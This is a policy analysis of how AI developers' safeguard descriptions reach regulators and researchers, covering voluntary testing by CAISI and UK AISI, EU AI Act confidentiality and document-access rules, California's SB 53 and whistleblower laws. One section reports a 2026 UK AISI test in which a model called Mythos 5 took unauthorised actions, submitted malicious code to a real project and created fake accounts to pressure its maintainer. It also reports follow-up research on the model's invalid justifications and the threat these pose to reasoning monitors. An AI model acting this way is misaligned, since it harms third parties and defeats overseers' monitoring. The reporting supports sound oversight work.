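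OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. In it, the company describes itself as among the first to make voluntary agreements of this kind. According to an unsigned summary of the post, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year for capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It had also begun red-teaming OpenAI's agents, including ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and was in weekly contact with the company. The summary identifies the risk that these safeguards address, which is level 1.

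The institutes confirmed parts of the companies' accounts but added little detail. UK AISI wrote that both companies had given it "non-public tooling and safeguard details", which supports Anthropic's description of the access. In a 2025 statement, NIST credited the joint work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. NIST's statement is some evidence for the improvements, but it published no measurements that would let others check them.

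### What UK AISI published in 2026

UK AISI published much more in 2026, after one of its tests went wrong. In July it was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

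About 8% of the runs included an unauthorised action. The runs involved more than one model, so this isn't a failure rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, so the result is evidence about training rather than about those safeguards. Developers want a trained model to leave third parties alone even without a classifier monitoring it, and in these runs the training sometimes failed.

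UK AISI then investigated why the incident happened, and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that alignment failures contributed to it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test as a simulation, examined the model's reasoning, and asked it questions about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

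Mythos 5 really was in a simulation during the follow-up, so its belief was correct and its attacks were harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. The July incident supports this advice, because the model reasoned in much the same way when the people were real.

Given these findings, a developer's report that its model knows an action would be harmful is weak evidence that the model won't take it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models, and they warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. This is a concern for any developer that relies on reading its model's reasoning as a safeguard.

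The reports contain far more evidence of effect than anything the institutes published in 2025, but they don't identify the training methods that failed, so they reach only level 1 as descriptions of a safeguard. The same is true of Anthropic's later comparison of two of its models. According to Ticong, the company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. Researchers who wanted to copy the improvement couldn't learn from these figures what caused it.

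### When a developer declines

Mythos 5.1 was also the first Anthropic model released without first being tested by UK AISI. Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The *Financial Times* reported that the company declined to submit the model to UK AISI but gave similar American organisations access (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The decision prompted fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

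Anthropic has said publicly that it restricts Mythos 5.1 because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that others could misuse. At launch, only selected American organisations could use it, and Anthropic says it is working to expand access. This doesn't explain why it excluded a government testing body. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, after a US government review, but had still let UK AISI test it.

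The July incident may be one reason. Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring, so it may not have wanted to put another powerful model in a testing environment that had just failed. American policy may be another reason, since the government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed either explanation.

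The British government played down the dispute. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and neither side announced an end to the relationship. Within weeks, however, there were reports that OpenAI and, for the second time in a month, Anthropic would withhold new models from the institute (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

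UK AISI could still test Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 and which Anthropic released generally with stronger restrictions. Testers could attack its safeguards from outside, as any customer could. But without access to Mythos 5.1, they would find it hard to tell what those safeguards were preventing the model from doing, and they would have missed the period before launch, when a developer can most easily change the design.

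The public might never have known about any of this without the leak to the *Financial Times*. Someone can notice when a filing under SB 53 is late, because it has a deadline, but voluntary tests have no deadline. A developer could quietly stop offering its models for testing without breaking any published rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

Days after the Mythos 5.1 case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to closer scrutiny by embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Martino Lena compares the two decisions and observes that good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could explain either. She argues that the public shouldn't have to depend on a company's motives happening to favour safety.

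The two decisions are compatible, since a company may trust evaluators it has chosen, working on its own computers, more than a foreign government's laboratory. Embedded evaluators could also learn more than visiting testers, because they could watch engineers choose between safeguards, see which methods the company tried and abandoned, and examine models it never releases. But if the company chooses them and can end the arrangement, they are less independent than a government official, and being promised access doesn't mean they may publish what they find.

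The American government has meanwhile obtained promises from AI companies to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place, agreed to some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

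The roadmaps may be the most useful of these for outsiders, because a company can hardly announce a timeline for its safety controls without naming some of them, which would be level 2. The auditors could see more, but Stan notes that they have no set date for finishing their work. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no fine.

Governments could instead place their own staff inside frontier laboratories, as Hungary has proposed for EU safety teams, much as the SAFE AI Act would do with American evaluators. A permanent team would avoid the main weakness of the AI Office's written requests, which is that the office must know what to ask for before it can see anything. The team could also check a Model Report against the work it describes while the engineers who did that work were still available to answer questions.

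The proposal would face legal and practical obstacles. Most of the leading developers are American, and Article 92 gives the Commission access to models but not the right to place staff in a company's offices. A resident team would also see mostly research and development, and how far the AI Act covers that work is disputed. Unless the EU changed the law, it would probably need each company's consent, and the teams would then depend on the companies' goodwill, as UK AISI does. Martino Lena adds that even with full access, evaluators would still judge a model against standards set by its developer.

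## Confidentiality rules and the routes by which filings could reach researchers

Researchers can't read the documents that describe safeguards most fully. The table lists each type of document described so far and the level of detail a conscientious developer would probably reach in it, from 1 (that the developer addressed a risk) to 3 (how it built the safeguard).

| Where | Document | Recipient | Likely level | Public part |
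|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Technical file, including the detailed description of safeguards | AI Office, on request | 3 for models with systemic risk, otherwise 2 | None |
| EU | Information for downstream companies | Companies building on the model | 2 at most | None |
| EU | Summary of training content | Everyone | 2 at most | All |
| EU | Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | 2 | A summary, if "necessary" |
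| EU | Model Report | AI Office | 2, with test results and limitations | A summary, if "necessary" |
| EU | Serious incident report | AI Office, national authorities | 2 or 3 for a safeguard that failed | None |
| EU | Answers to information requests | AI Office | Up to 3 | None |
| US states | Safety framework | Everyone | 1 or 2 | All except marked redactions |
| US states | Transparency report or system card | Everyone | 1 or 2, sometimes with test results | All except marked redactions |
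| US states | Summary of risks from internal use | A state agency | 1 or 2 | None |
| US states | Critical incident report | A state agency | 1 at most | Anonymised yearly report (California, from 2027) |
| Illinois | Audit report, from 2028 | Developer, then state officials | 2, with an outside check | Redacted copy and summary |
| US | Answers to subpoenas | Attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | Up to 3 | None, unless a lawsuit quotes them |
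| US and UK | Design details shared for testing | CAISI, UK AISI | 3 | Whatever the company or institute publishes |

Documents that the law makes public are unlikely to go above level 2. Any document that could reach level 3 goes to officials or testers, or stays with the company.

Researchers can use public-records laws to obtain some of these files, but only those that an authority holds. The AI Office can't release a technical file it has never requested from the company. In Europe, the best document to ask for is the Model Report, because the AI Office receives one for every systemic-risk model whose developer signed the code.

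### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information. It protects, in particular, trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Samwald and colleagues note that the code's safety chapter applies the same rule to everything signatories send the AI Office.

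Article 78 protects only the confidential information in a document, so a sentence in a Model Report that repeats the company's published system card isn't secret. The protection of trade secrets also has exceptions, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, such as those for freedom of expression and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. By 2035, the AI Office may no longer have the Model Reports from 2026.

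Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice favours trade secrecy over regulators' need for information. That criticism concerns what officials can obtain, whereas the main obstacle for outsiders is the EU's law on access to documents.

### The right to ask for EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold. An American researcher in Boston would need to ask a European colleague to apply. Commission staff have a general duty of confidentiality, but under the Commission's Rules of Procedure (European Commission, 2024), this duty doesn't override the right of access.

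The right has exceptions. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

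Applicants find it hard to prove an overriding public interest. A legal study of the test is titled *Anaemic existence of the overriding public interest in disclosure*. In the EU General Court's *Batchelor v European Commission* (2026), a lawyer for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sought 15 internal documents about the decision to regulate the company as a "gatekeeper". He argued that the public had an interest in knowing how the Commission applied a new law. The court found this too general, because an applicant has to point to specific circumstances and show precisely how releasing the documents would serve the public interest. It added that transparency carries less weight for administrative files than for lawmaking.

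The courts also allow institutions to presume that releasing certain types of document would cause harm, without examining each one. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* traces these presumptions to earlier rulings on state aid and merger files. The Commission's 2024 rules list the types of document it presumes to be secret, including files under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms, "and comparable administrative procedures". Privacy International objects that no court had recognised a presumption for either law. The General Court could have settled this for the Digital Markets Act in *Batchelor*, but it upheld the refusal of access on another ground, to protect ongoing court proceedings.

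The list doesn't mention the AI Act, but the Commission could describe the Act's procedures as "comparable". AsktheEU's *All material relating to interpretation of the DMA* (2025) records an earlier use of analogy, in which the Commission refused a request about Meta in full by likening the file to those in merger and antitrust cases. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, took the Commission to court over the rules in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025).

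### Asking for the mitigation section of a Model Report

Suppose a researcher in Dublin wants to know how a company keeps its new model from helping people make biological weapons. Under the European Commission's rules, her request would go like this:

1. **She applies.** She gives her name and address and asks for "the description of safety mitigations in the Model Report on model X". She can't ask for a list of the companies that filter biology data, because the Commission refuses requests that would require it to create a new document.
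2. **The Commission looks for an obvious reason to refuse.** It has 15 working days to reply, or 30 if the request is complex. If the section is clearly confidential, it can refuse without asking the company.
3. **If the answer isn't clear, it consults the company.** The company gets at least five working days to object. If it doesn't reply, the Commission decides alone. The Commission must release anything the company has already published.
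4. **The Commission decides.** It can refuse, release the section or release part of it. If it wants to release something over the company's objection, it must wait ten working days so that the company can go to court.
5. **She asks for a review.** She has 15 working days to do this, and the Commission's Secretary-General makes the new decision with the agreement of its lawyers.
6. **She sues or complains.** The General Court can annul a refusal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration, can only recommend a different answer.

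The Commission would probably refuse, or release only what the company has already published. To show an overriding public interest, the researcher needs a specific reason. She might argue that evaluators have found a way past a common type of classifier, and that the public needs to know whether this model relies on that type. But the more convincingly she shows that the information would expose a weakness, the more easily the Commission can reply that attackers could use it too.

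Because a document released under the regulation becomes available to everyone, the Commission can't show the section only to her, and officials have to assess her request as if an attacker had made it.

### The request for X's risk report

No decision on a request for a Model Report appears to be public. The closest case is *X's DSA risk assessment*. The DSA requires X, the social network, to give the Commission a yearly report on the risks of its service. The journalist Alexander Fanta asked for the first report in September 2023, two weeks after the Commission received it.

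The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) states that the Commission refused access to the report in November 2023, citing X's commercial interests. The Commission opened an investigation of X that December and confirmed the refusal in June 2024, citing the investigation as well. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure and did not assess the report.

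The European Ombudsman recommended in November 2025 that the Commission assess the report individually and release as much of it as possible. The Commission declined, arguing that releasing a report before X published it would deprive the company of its right to redact secrets, and that the wish to check a platform's compliance was a private interest. On 7 May 2026, the Ombudsman found maladministration and closed the case. More than two and a half years after the request, the only public version was the one X had published with its own redactions, which the Commission said it had not contested.

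A researcher who wants a Model Report has a weaker case than the journalist did. The Ombudsman's main argument was that the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports, so platforms can't expect all of the contents to stay secret. Developers only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only where "necessary". But the Commission can't refuse access by citing an investigation unless it has opened one.

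Courts can overturn a refusal to release documents, but slowly. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that the General Court ruled for ClientEarth in March 2026, in a dispute dating back to 2021. Some AI developers release several new models a year, so documents obtained after that long would mostly describe the safeguards on models the company had already replaced.

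### California's exemption

Section 22757.13(f) of California's SB 53 exempts critical incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use of models, and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. The exemption has no public-interest test and doesn't require officials to look for parts they could release.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on access to public records. In its finding, the Legislature said that such reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and it didn't mention trade secrets. This justification is persuasive for a report on an ongoing attack, but less so for a two-year-old summary of how a company monitored an internal model.

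The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services (OES) may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision doesn't list the summaries of internal use, so they are the most restricted of the three. A researcher might still learn from OES how many summaries it has received and what filing schedules companies have chosen, because the exemption covers the reports and doesn't clearly extend to letters about them.

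### Requests to the testing institutes

The US Freedom of Information Act applies to CAISI because it is part of a federal agency. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Until 2019, if a company had been required to supply information, courts generally allowed an agency to withhold it only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

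The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has given an assurance of privacy.

A company's account of how it trained a classifier would easily meet this definition. A 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee some harm from releasing it, but courts have disagreed about how much that adds to Exemption 4. The exemption has no public-interest test, so a researcher can't obtain a filing by showing that its release would make people safer.

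CAISI's own test results are less clearly exempt, because CAISI produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. But federal law gives extra protection to work done under cooperative research and development agreements between government laboratories and companies. An agency can withhold the results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. If CAISI's testing agreements take this form, the results could stay secret until long after a newer model has replaced the one tested.

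A researcher has somewhat better odds in Britain, where the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI as part of the government and anyone in the world can use it. Section 41 exempts information that an outsider gave the government in confidence, which would probably cover the classifier details that Anthropic shared in 2025. To withhold its own findings, UK AISI would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for commercial interests (section 43) and national security (section 24). Both require it to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt without that test.

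Applicants can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can order release. A British researcher can therefore get a binding decision without going to court, which isn't possible in the EU.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help someone get around a safeguard. Designers of encryption can publish their methods because the protection depends on a secret key. A classifier has no such key, so someone who knows its training examples and cut-off score can look for requests it will miss. This is a good reason to withhold much of level 3 and many of the limitations in a Model Report, but not the name of every safeguard. For example, an attacker who learns that a company filtered dangerous biology out of its training data would still have to supply the missing knowledge to the model.

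Trade secrets are also a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding their names, since OpenAI, Google and xAI already publish the names of some of their safeguards. Courts sometimes protect technical detail. Chambers and Partners' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* describes a ruling that put a company's commercial interests first in a dispute over a Covid-19 vaccine, though an appeal is pending.

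Officials also worry that companies will put less in their filings if they expect outsiders to read them. In the X case, the Commission argued that disclosure would undermine the purpose of risk reporting and the Commission's dialogue with the platform. The European Ombudsman replied that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't.

That reply is only partly convincing when applied to AI developers. The AI Office can fine a company for a misleading answer, but it would struggle to prove that the company knew of a weakness and described it too vaguely. CAISI and UK AISI have even less power, because developers can stop giving them models, as Anthropic reportedly did to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1. The risk that companies would be less candid is therefore a serious reason to keep test findings and stated limitations confidential, at least until the company has fixed the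 problem, but a poor reason to hide a plain list of safeguards, since the code requires developers to report all of them anyway.

### Experts who can read the filings

The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, may include the first academics to see detailed accounts of safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can request information from a company on the panel's behalf and appoint panel members to evaluate a model. For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for any access the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights.

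The panel's experts can't publish what they learn, because Article 78 applies to them too. If one discovered that every company relied on the same fragile technique, she couldn't write a paper about it. She could persuade the AI Office to ask companies about the technique, or persuade a majority of the panel to issue a formal alert, but other researchers would benefit only indirectly.

Under the EU AI Act's *Art. 75 Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance*, if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The national authority, too, must keep this information confidential.

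### Aggregated reports and redacted copies

The AI Office could publish totals without releasing any individual filing. The Digital Services Act provides a precedent. Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released First report* describes a November 2025 report on the most common risks of large platforms and ways to reduce them.

A similar report on AI could state, to use invented numbers, that seven of nine developers filter biology data before training and four of nine monitor their models' reasoning. Researchers could then learn whether anyone uses the methods they study, which they can't determine from public documents. With so few developers, readers could sometimes work out who uses which method, and a count of nine out of nine would show that all of them do. But readers would learn only the name of the method, which has little value to a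 competitor or an attacker. The AI Office would also need to define terms such as "filtering" so that they meant the same thing in every Model Report. Of the routes that start from the filings, this one seems the most promising, because few of the serious arguments for secrecy apply to it.

Redacted copies would reveal more but take more work. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can already require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted copy, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. However, this procedure applies only in formal proceedings that could lead to a fine, and its main purpose is to let the accused company see the evidence. Extending it to Model Reports would give researchers something like SB 53's marked redactions, in a document with far more detail about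 safeguards.

### Secure reading rooms

In a secure reading room, approved people can read confidential documents but not take copies away. The European Commission has already provided for something similar. After it sends a company its preliminary findings, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can see the unredacted file, if necessary only at the Commission's premises. They can't share it with the company or use it for any other purpose.

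The Commission therefore accepts that outsiders can read secrets under strict conditions. Researchers would need a different arrangement because they want to publish. Officials could check their drafts for secrets first, as statistical agencies do for users of confidential census data. Giving academics this access would probably require a new law, since neither Article 78 nor the 2026 regulation provides it. Oxford Law Blogs proposes confidential but enforceable access for regulators, and lawmakers could extend it to vetted researchers.

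The ordinary access rules provide for consulting documents "on the spot" as a convenience when files are large or unwieldy. This doesn't let anyone read a document that the Commission would otherwise withhold.

### Measure 3.5 and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can also study a company's safeguards without seeing any filing. Under Measure 3.5 of the code, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after release. The access covers the most capable public version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, both versions' chains of thought. The duty doesn't apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

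Unlike panel members, these evaluators can publish. Samwald and colleagues bar signatories from retaliating against them if they don't misuse user data, endanger the public, deliberately disrupt the service or threaten anyone with their findings. Evaluators must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses, which can't let the company block or delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

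A longer delay is possible only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This exception could leave the rule with little effect, since a company can make that argument about almost any serious weakness it hasn't fixed. The measure sets no maximum for the longer delay and doesn't name anyone to settle disputes.

Evaluators can compare the two versions to measure the combined effect of the removable safeguards. They may also find clues to individual methods, because a company can't easily restore knowledge it filtered out before training, as it can switch off a classifier. If the version with the fewest safeguards does very well on chemistry but unusually badly on pathogens, the company probably filtered its biology data. Evaluators could then publish a level 2 finding that the company never disclosed, though they would first have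 to rule out other reasons for the model's weakness in biology.

The code doesn't define "adequate number", and companies choose evaluators using criteria they write and publish themselves. A company could therefore admit a few friendly laboratories and reject its most persistent critics, as long as its criteria were "suitable".

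## Whistleblower protection as a check on filings

Developers write almost every document that describes their safeguards, and few readers can check these documents, though some employees can. They may know that the company never switched on a classifier promised in its framework, that a manager loosened a classifier's cut-off score after customers complained, or that a test described as thorough in the system card took one afternoon.

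Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco finds in the logs that the company switched off its biology classifier for some business customers three weeks ago, breaking a promise in its framework. She could tell an official which safeguard is off, for whom and since when. She might also be able to explain how the safeguard works, which would be level 3. Whether she dares to report any of this may depend on how well the law protects her if the company finds out.

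### Section 1107 of California's Labor Code

SB 53 added section 1107 to California's Labor Code. Under the text passed by the Legislature, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish one who does. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports. An engineer with reasonable cause to report an inadequate classifier would therefore be protected even if the company had replaced it with a better one without her knowledge.

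A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, finds this ambiguous because it could include all information security staff or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. An engineer who maintains the classifier probably qualifies, but one who looks after business accounts and noticed the gap by chance probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify either, although companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety.

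A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits journalists, outside safety groups and the general public. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) and LawAI both call it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

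Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and on what they have done in response. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. An internal report may be the quickest way to get the classifier switched back on.

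The anonymity offers weak protection, though. If only six people can see those logs, the company can guess who reported the problem, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly forbid it from trying to find out. LawAI also found a gap in the drafting, because covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107 if the company identified and fired her.

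If the company fires the engineer, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up.

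Lawyers disagree about what an engineer could win by suing over retaliation. Luskin complains that the law's whistleblower section doesn't spell out back pay or damages, while Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Greenberg Traurig's reading is more plausible because the section preserves remedies available under other state laws. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large, so the engineer's lawsuit would be a much bigger deterrent.

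### Employees outside the safety team

An engineer who isn't a covered employee can use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reasonably believes the law has been violated and reports it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with it. Because SB 53 made frameworks binding, section 1102.5 now covers reports that a developer has broken its promises about safeguards. It also protects reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which section 1107 doesn't list.

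An employee's protection depends on what the company promised in its framework. If the framework mentions only "appropriate safeguards", she may have no violation to report. To be protected, she would then have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe there is a danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Vague wording in a framework therefore makes reporting riskier for employees.

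### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected far more people. In July 2025 the bill covered contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September, limiting who qualified and what they could report. His article in the San Francisco Public Press quotes two groups that had supported an early draft and regretted the changes. Tracy Rosenberg of one group, Oakland Privacy, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to predict how much damage a risk would cause.

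Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people could lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Senator Scott Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, but called it a bold step to protect reports about practices that may not be illegal. Winshell replies that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, and that they cover contractors too.

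The critics are right about who qualifies for protection. The governor's working group had recommended protecting contractors, and Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weak where the only outside recipients are officials. But Winshell goes too far when he writes that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, or if they foresee a catastrophe. He relies on the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines whose job qualifies but doesn't limit what they may report. Any employee can report that the company has broken a promise in its framework before anyone gets hurt. Rosenberg's objection still holds where the company hasn't broken a promise.

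### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of their connection to a whistleblower. LawAI regards the lack of such protection in California's SB 53 as a real deterrent, because in many San Francisco-area couples both partners work in AI.

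A whistleblower can report through the company's internal channel or go straight to an authority. If she reports internally, the company must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can send her questions through it without learning who she is. If the company demotes her after she reports, it has to prove that it had a proper reason, and no employment contract can waive her rights.

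The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if they reasonably fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

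The whistleblower's report has to concern a breach of the Act. Following the code of practice is voluntary, so an inaccurate Model Report isn't automatically a breach. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and she could reasonably argue that switching off the main biology safeguard violates that duty.

Under Measure 8.3 of the code, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, making the policy easy to find (perhaps by publishing it online), and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, joined by "and/or", an employee probably couldn't sue over any one of them.

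This leaves a gap between the two systems. The AI Office receives the fullest descriptions of safeguards, but most leading developers are American, and so presumably are most of the engineers who could tell it that a description is wrong. An engineer in San Francisco could still send the AI Office a report, but Section 1107 doesn't list foreign authorities, and she would struggle to enforce a European ban on retaliation against an employer in California.

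### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of legal violations and of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and LawAI points out that harm to a single person can be enough. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois has used a similar test in its general Whistleblower Act since January 2025. On this point, both states' general laws protect an ordinary AI employee better than California's AI-specific law does.

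No federal law covers AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups support the bill, but Legisletter's tracker *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the protections' best chance of a vote.

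The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. An employee who wins her case would get her job back, double her lost pay, and compensation, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration. The bill covers reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". The engineer would need to rely on the danger provision, because breaking a framework violates California law, not federal law.

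The table compares her options:

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can act |
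| New York, general law | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of any law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Public bodies, supervisors |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Violations of state or federal law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Government agencies, supervisors |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, AI Office; the public under certain conditions |
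| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Violations of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, also contained whistleblower protections. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls them the draft's strongest provision and notes that they would cover the whole industry, not only the largest developers. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could have overridden the state frontier laws, so employees might have gained a federal right to report while losing the state duties that make many false claims about safeguards illegal.

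### OpenAI's exit agreements

Interest in these laws grew after a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it.

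In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. Senators took up the issue that summer. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes employees' worries that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing, despite its July 2023 pledge to the White House.

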